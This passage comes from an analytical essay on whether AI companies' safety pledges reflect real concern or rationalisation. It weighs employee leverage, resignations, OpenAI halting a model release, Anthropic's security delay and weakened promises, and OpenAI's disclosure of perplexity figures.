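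Employees can also make a profit-seeking company behave as if it cared about safety. If restraint costs the company 10 and losing worried researchers would cost it 12, restraint is cheaper. This influence lasts only as long as the company needs those researchers. If AI could do enough of their work to cut that loss to 4, the company would stop restraining itself, though nobody's values had changed. AI may already be starting to weaken employees' influence in this way. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

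Resignations also change the mix of views among those who remain. If five of ten senior researchers are strongly concerned about safety and four of those five resign, the concerned share falls from a half to a sixth. A researcher who leaves in protest may therefore make the company less cautious, unless the departure alarms its customers, regulators or remaining staff.

One payoff function may still be a good approximation for a single decision by a chief executive with firm control. OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns is harder to classify. Its leaders may have shared the concerns, learned something from them, or feared what the researchers would do if the company went ahead.

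### Rationalisation or reason?

Sceptics think AI companies' statements about safety mostly justify what they would have done anyway. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay on the dangers of powerful AI read partly like "a positioning statement". The sceptics' best evidence is that the beliefs that permit a company to keep racing are also the most convenient for it to hold. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's November essay for why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why he would notice if it couldn't. Leaders can hold such beliefs because they are convenient and still be sincere.

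The companies have also weakened promises when keeping them required more sacrifice. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and Mowshowitz says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly because both companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei presents Anthropic's latest measures as experiments, so the company can end them without breaking a promise.

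Some decisions followed standards the companies had set in advance, which is the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold before Astra came close to it, and slowed down when it had only preliminary evidence that the model might reach it. A company looking for excuses could have waited for proof. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security and related work and was transferring more than 100 others. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but this is the company's own account. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices.

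In November, OpenAI published internal perplexity measurements, which show how well its models predict text, as a possible basis for shared safety limits. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, accepts that this was a real sacrifice. But a selfish company might make the same sacrifice if it expected the disclosure to lead to a profitable agreement to pace development.

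Both views can be partly right because they explain different decisions. The evidence that concern changes companies' decisions consists mostly of weeks of delay, extra monitoring and one cancelled release. The case for rationalisation is strongest on the question of whether to build superintelligence, where none of these companies has acted against its commercial interest. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, but it has not yet had to make that choice.

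A smaller test of Anthropic's values will come in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by then. If Anthropic finishes the work on time, outsiders will learn little. If it doesn't, and a rival has released a better model in the meantime, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting when it has more to lose by waiting than it did in November.
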